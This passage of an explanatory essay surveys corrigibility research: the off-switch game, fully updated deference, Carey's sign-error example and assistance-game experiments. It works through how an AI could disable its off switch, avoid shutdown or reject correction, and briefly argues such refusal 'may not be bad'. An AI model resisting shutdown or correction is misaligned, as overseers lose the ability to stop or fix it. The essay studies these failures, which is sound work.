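If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, which are worth 1.04 to her, rather than one of each, which is worth 1. But if she made two paperclips here, the robot would conclude that she strongly prefers them. By making one of each, she gives up 0.04 in the first round but shows the robot that her preference is weak, and she ends up 3.16 better off overall.

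The designers of such a robot don't have to write down the human's reward function, and the robot can act before it has finished inferring it. The designers still assume that Ines has a reward function and knows it, that the robot's candidates include it, and that the robot has a good enough model of how she acts on it. That model, the robot's assumption about Ines's strategy, is the planner from the earlier sections.

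### Accepting the off switch

An uncertain AI may also have a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, which lets the human switch it off if she objects.

Suppose the robot is considering selling Ines's old piano. It estimates an 80% chance that the sale would be worth 5 to her, and a 20% chance that it would be worth −10 because the piano was her mother's. Selling at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for Ines to decide, and she always decides correctly, the sale goes ahead only when it is good for her. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, which makes it the robot's best option.

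Now suppose Ines makes the wrong decision some fraction *e* of the time, in either direction. Waiting is then worth 4(1 − *e*) − 2*e* = 4 − 6*e*, which is better than selling at once only if *e* is below one third. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will put up with:

| Robot's probability that the sale is good for Ines | Value of selling at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate at which it stops waiting |
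|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| 98% | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4% |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | Any errors at all |

A machine shouldn't always defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. They also warn against making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is less confident than the evidence warrants becomes ineffective. In their simulations, this loss of effectiveness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

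"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges an important limitation of its model, in which the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the piano in some other way, it might disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

### After the AI has learned what it can

Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. In Arbital's example, an AI thinks that one of three utility functions is correct and that people know which. It starts to maximise the first, sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, and concludes that the correct one must be the second or the third. If a compromise between those two would score 0.5 whichever is correct, and people left to themselves would achieve 0.7, the AI would accept being shut down. But if it could also avoid shutdown, keep studying people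 until it knew which function was correct, and then achieve 0.95, it would prefer to do that. It can see this option before it has learned anything.

Making the AI unable to learn from people's behaviour would also remove its reason to defer to them. It defers because it believes that what people do depends on which utility function is correct, and if that is true, it can learn by watching them. Once it has learned everything it can, it averages over any remaining uncertainty and acts like an AI with one fixed utility function.

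This may not be bad. If the AI has arrived at the correct function, its refusal to be switched off is like a parent ignoring a toddler's angry wish that the parent would disappear. The AI would also have good reason to learn carefully. If it expected a billion years of influence, it could study people for a thousand years using only a millionth of its time. The objection therefore depends on the AI arriving at the wrong function, which in turn depends on the candidate functions and the model of human behaviour it starts with.

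Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates a bad set of candidate utility functions with an AI that is going to cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite colour, but isn't sure which colour that is. People can teach this AI about colours, but if every function it considers is about paperclips, they can't teach it that they don't want any paperclips.

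A wrong model of behaviour can do the same damage even when the correct function is among the candidates. Suppose the robot assumes that people use the things they value. Ines keeps the piano in memory of her mother and hasn't played it for ten years. If the robot thinks a day without playing is just 1% more likely when she doesn't value the piano, and counts each day as separate evidence, then 3,650 such days multiply the odds against her valuing it by 1.01³⁶⁵⁰, or about 6 million billion. When she objects to the sale, the robot may think her objection is a thousand times more likely if she values the piano. The odds against her valuing it are still about 6,000 billion to one, so the robot concludes she has made a mistake.

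The robot would have believed her if it had asked her on the first day. An AI with a wrong model can become less willing to accept correction as it observes more. This is the main reason I think Arbital's objection is serious.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) works through an example of a programming error. A risky action is worth 2 to the human half the time and −50 the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the AI's reward function makes the −50 look like +54. An AI with this error takes the risky action whatever people tell it. The harmful case therefore happens 5% of the time, for an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 that people could gain at best. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the AI decides for itself whether to obey it.

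If the designers hard-wire obedience to the switch, people can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But a faulty AI will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can. A large reward for being shut down makes even a working AI shut itself down. A reward exactly equal to what the AI would otherwise have expected works if avoiding the switch has some disadvantage for the AI, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit. Carey argued for shutdown systems that rely on one small, verified component instead of on a correct reward function and correct starting probabilities.

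*Corrigibility* is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward function can guarantee corrigibility in every environment where an agent can be switched off, tamper with its own rewards or cause a catastrophe. The paper proposes several separate reward functions in strict order of priority, with safety first, so the agent considers its task only when choosing among the actions that the safety functions allow. Such an agent violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, because no gain on the task can make up for any loss of safety. Its designers don't have to decide how much safety to trade for better task performance, but they do have to define safety well enough to give it absolute priority.

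### Recent tests of inferring a person's goal

Even an assistant with no programming errors can leave a person unable to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. Two blocks are already stacked. The person wants either a tall shape or a low one. The next block can go on top or at the side for the tall shape, but must go at the side for the low one.

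Suppose the robot starts with a 25% probability that Ines wants the low shape, and she puts a block at the side. A robot that expects her to act as if she were alone reasons that she would certainly do this for the low shape, and would do it half the time for the tall one. Its probability for the low shape rises to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

This is still below one half, so the robot adds a block on top and completes the tall shape. The robot would also have completed the tall shape if Ines had put her block on top. Whenever the robot starts below one third, nothing Ines does can get her the low shape, even if the robot assumes that she never makes mistakes.

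The proposed remedy is for the robot to expect her to communicate. Someone who wants the tall shape can make that clear by putting the block on top, so the robot should take a block at the side to mean the low shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in a certain class of games. Other researchers have worried that such a robot depends more on people behaving as it expects. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it gives people more control over the outcome in any case, because it responds more strongly to what they do. That seems right for someone who has learned how the robot reacts, but a newcomer who wants the tall shape and casually starts at the side would get the low one.

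*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested assistance games with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier studies had used fewer than 20. An assistant helped people build houses in a version of the game Minecraft without being told which of the possible houses they wanted. It used a neural network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, and searched through possible plans before acting. Each correct change to the building earned 1 point and each incorrect one lost 1.

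| Simulated person building | Share of the house completed | Person's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.8% | 200 |
| With a standard reinforcement-learning assistant | 71.6% | 203 |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

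This is good evidence that a machine can work out a complicated goal from someone's behaviour without first listing every possibility. But each game had a particular house as its goal, so there was a correct answer, and the assistant had trained on similar houses. Laidlaw and colleagues also stress that an assistant needs an accurate model of the people it helps.

### Instructions, principles and rated answers

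Developers of today's language models don't begin with anyone's utility function either. A model first learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that on people's ratings, usually through a Bradley–Terry reward model. The ratings produce a score for an answer to a request, which is much narrower in scope than a score for a world-state.

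The leading developers also write down how they want their models to behave, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in a constitution for its Claude models. The Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of a company building a product on the model, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution leaves more to the model's judgement, but generally puts safety ahead of helpfulness when they conflict. Developers use such principles in training, for example by having a model grade answers against them. Within these limits, the user's instructions set the goal of each conversation.

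None of these methods is meant to recover what a person values overall. Ratings show which answers raters tended to prefer, written principles record what a developer decided, and an instruction expresses what somebody wants at the moment. If Ines asks for advice about the post abroad, a model can describe the considerations on each side without an estimate of how much weight she gives her career, because she makes the decision herself. It still has to interpret her request, as the AI had to interpret Fred's request for box A, and it has to guess more of her trade-offs as she hands over more decisions.

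Ratings have weaknesses even for this smaller purpose. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that training for highly rated single answers rewards answers that fool the raters and makes a model less likely to ask what the user meant. They suggest that assistance games could eventually replace this stage of training, since an assistant's success would then depend on the user's real goal instead of on a rating. But developers don't design the reasoning inside a trained network. Many internal programs could behave well in training, and only some would represent uncertainty about the user's goal in the way the theory requires.

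### Knowing values and pursuing them

People argued about whether capable machines would learn human values long before these models existed. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard said that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to learn what people value. People learn one another's values by spending a long time together, and he expected more intelligent machines to do the same. He compared values to language. Linguists had spent generations writing down rules, and programs based on those rules worked poorly, while programs that learned statistically from real usage did better.

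Muehlhauser agreed that a superintelligent machine could learn human values, if the request made sense at all, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". He compared getting the first such machine to maximise those values to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

Hibbard's comparison has held up well. Eleven years later, Barnett made much the same claim with GPT-4 as a working example, and Yudkowsky answered him much as Muehlhauser had answered Hibbard. A language model's sensible answers to ethical questions are strong evidence that a machine can represent ordinary human judgements, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it were acting on its own, because a system could give the same answers by predicting what a thoughtful person would write. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to the machine as much as to Ines, though researchers can rerun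 a model thousands of times and examine its internal workings, which they can't do with a person.

Barnett's idea of using a model's judgements as the value function would avoid the question of what the model itself is pursuing, since a second system would look for plans that the model approves. But the more plans that system searches, the more reliable the model's judgements have to be. Suppose the model wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. A person who shows it ten plans will probably never see this error. A system that searches through a billion harmful plans will find about a thousand that the model approves, and if the model also rates them unusually highly, the system will choose one of them.

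Hibbard thought some mistakes would be easy to avoid. He argued that every reasonable person ranks human extinction last, so a utility function derived from people's values shouldn't lead to it. Even a crude model of human values probably includes that ranking. It is less help with futures in which everyone survives but has lost something that nobody thought to mention. Hibbard also acknowledged that some people want other groups destroyed or subjugated, and he thought designers might need "semantic surgery" to remove such wishes before building the function. Most people would support removing them, but somebody has to decide which wishes to remove. He was more worried about an AI that accurately served a few powerful people than about one that failed to learn anybody's values.

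### Standards instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. A preference leaves out the reasons behind it. Ines may prefer the post abroad because she is ambitious, feels she owes it to her mentor, or fears being left behind, and assigning the post a number doesn't record which. The reason matters once circumstances change, as it did for de Blanc's agent when its corridor grew by a square. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that it may be impossible to measure people's values on one scale, and that an AI can behave sensibly without maximising expected utility.

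"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI should follow standards suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A good accountant, for example, keeps honest books and explains the risks of a decision without working out the client's complete utility function. Two people can agree that an assistant shouldn't lie to either of them, even if they rank most possible futures differently. Designers therefore wouldn't need to infer each person's utility function and add the functions up. Somebody would still have to interpret the standards, and people would have to agree on who takes part in the negotiation.

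One difficulty is that standards don't settle every choice. Suppose an AI manages a region's reservoirs during a drought. Its standards require it to keep the hospitals supplied and to treat farmers equally, but they don't specify how many lost harvests would justify a lower risk of shortages next year. If the AI has to choose without asking anyone, it will make that trade-off whether or not its designers thought about it.

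A defender of role-based standards can answer that the AI needs only a rough ranking of the few outcomes it faces, and that it can leave the hard cases to the people responsible for the water, as human engineers do. This answer is convincing as long as those people understand the choice and have time to make it. But the AI Yudkowsky had in mind in 2004 would act across the whole world, much faster than anyone could check its decisions, and in situations for which no profession has standards. It would need some way to rank outcomes when there is nobody to ask.
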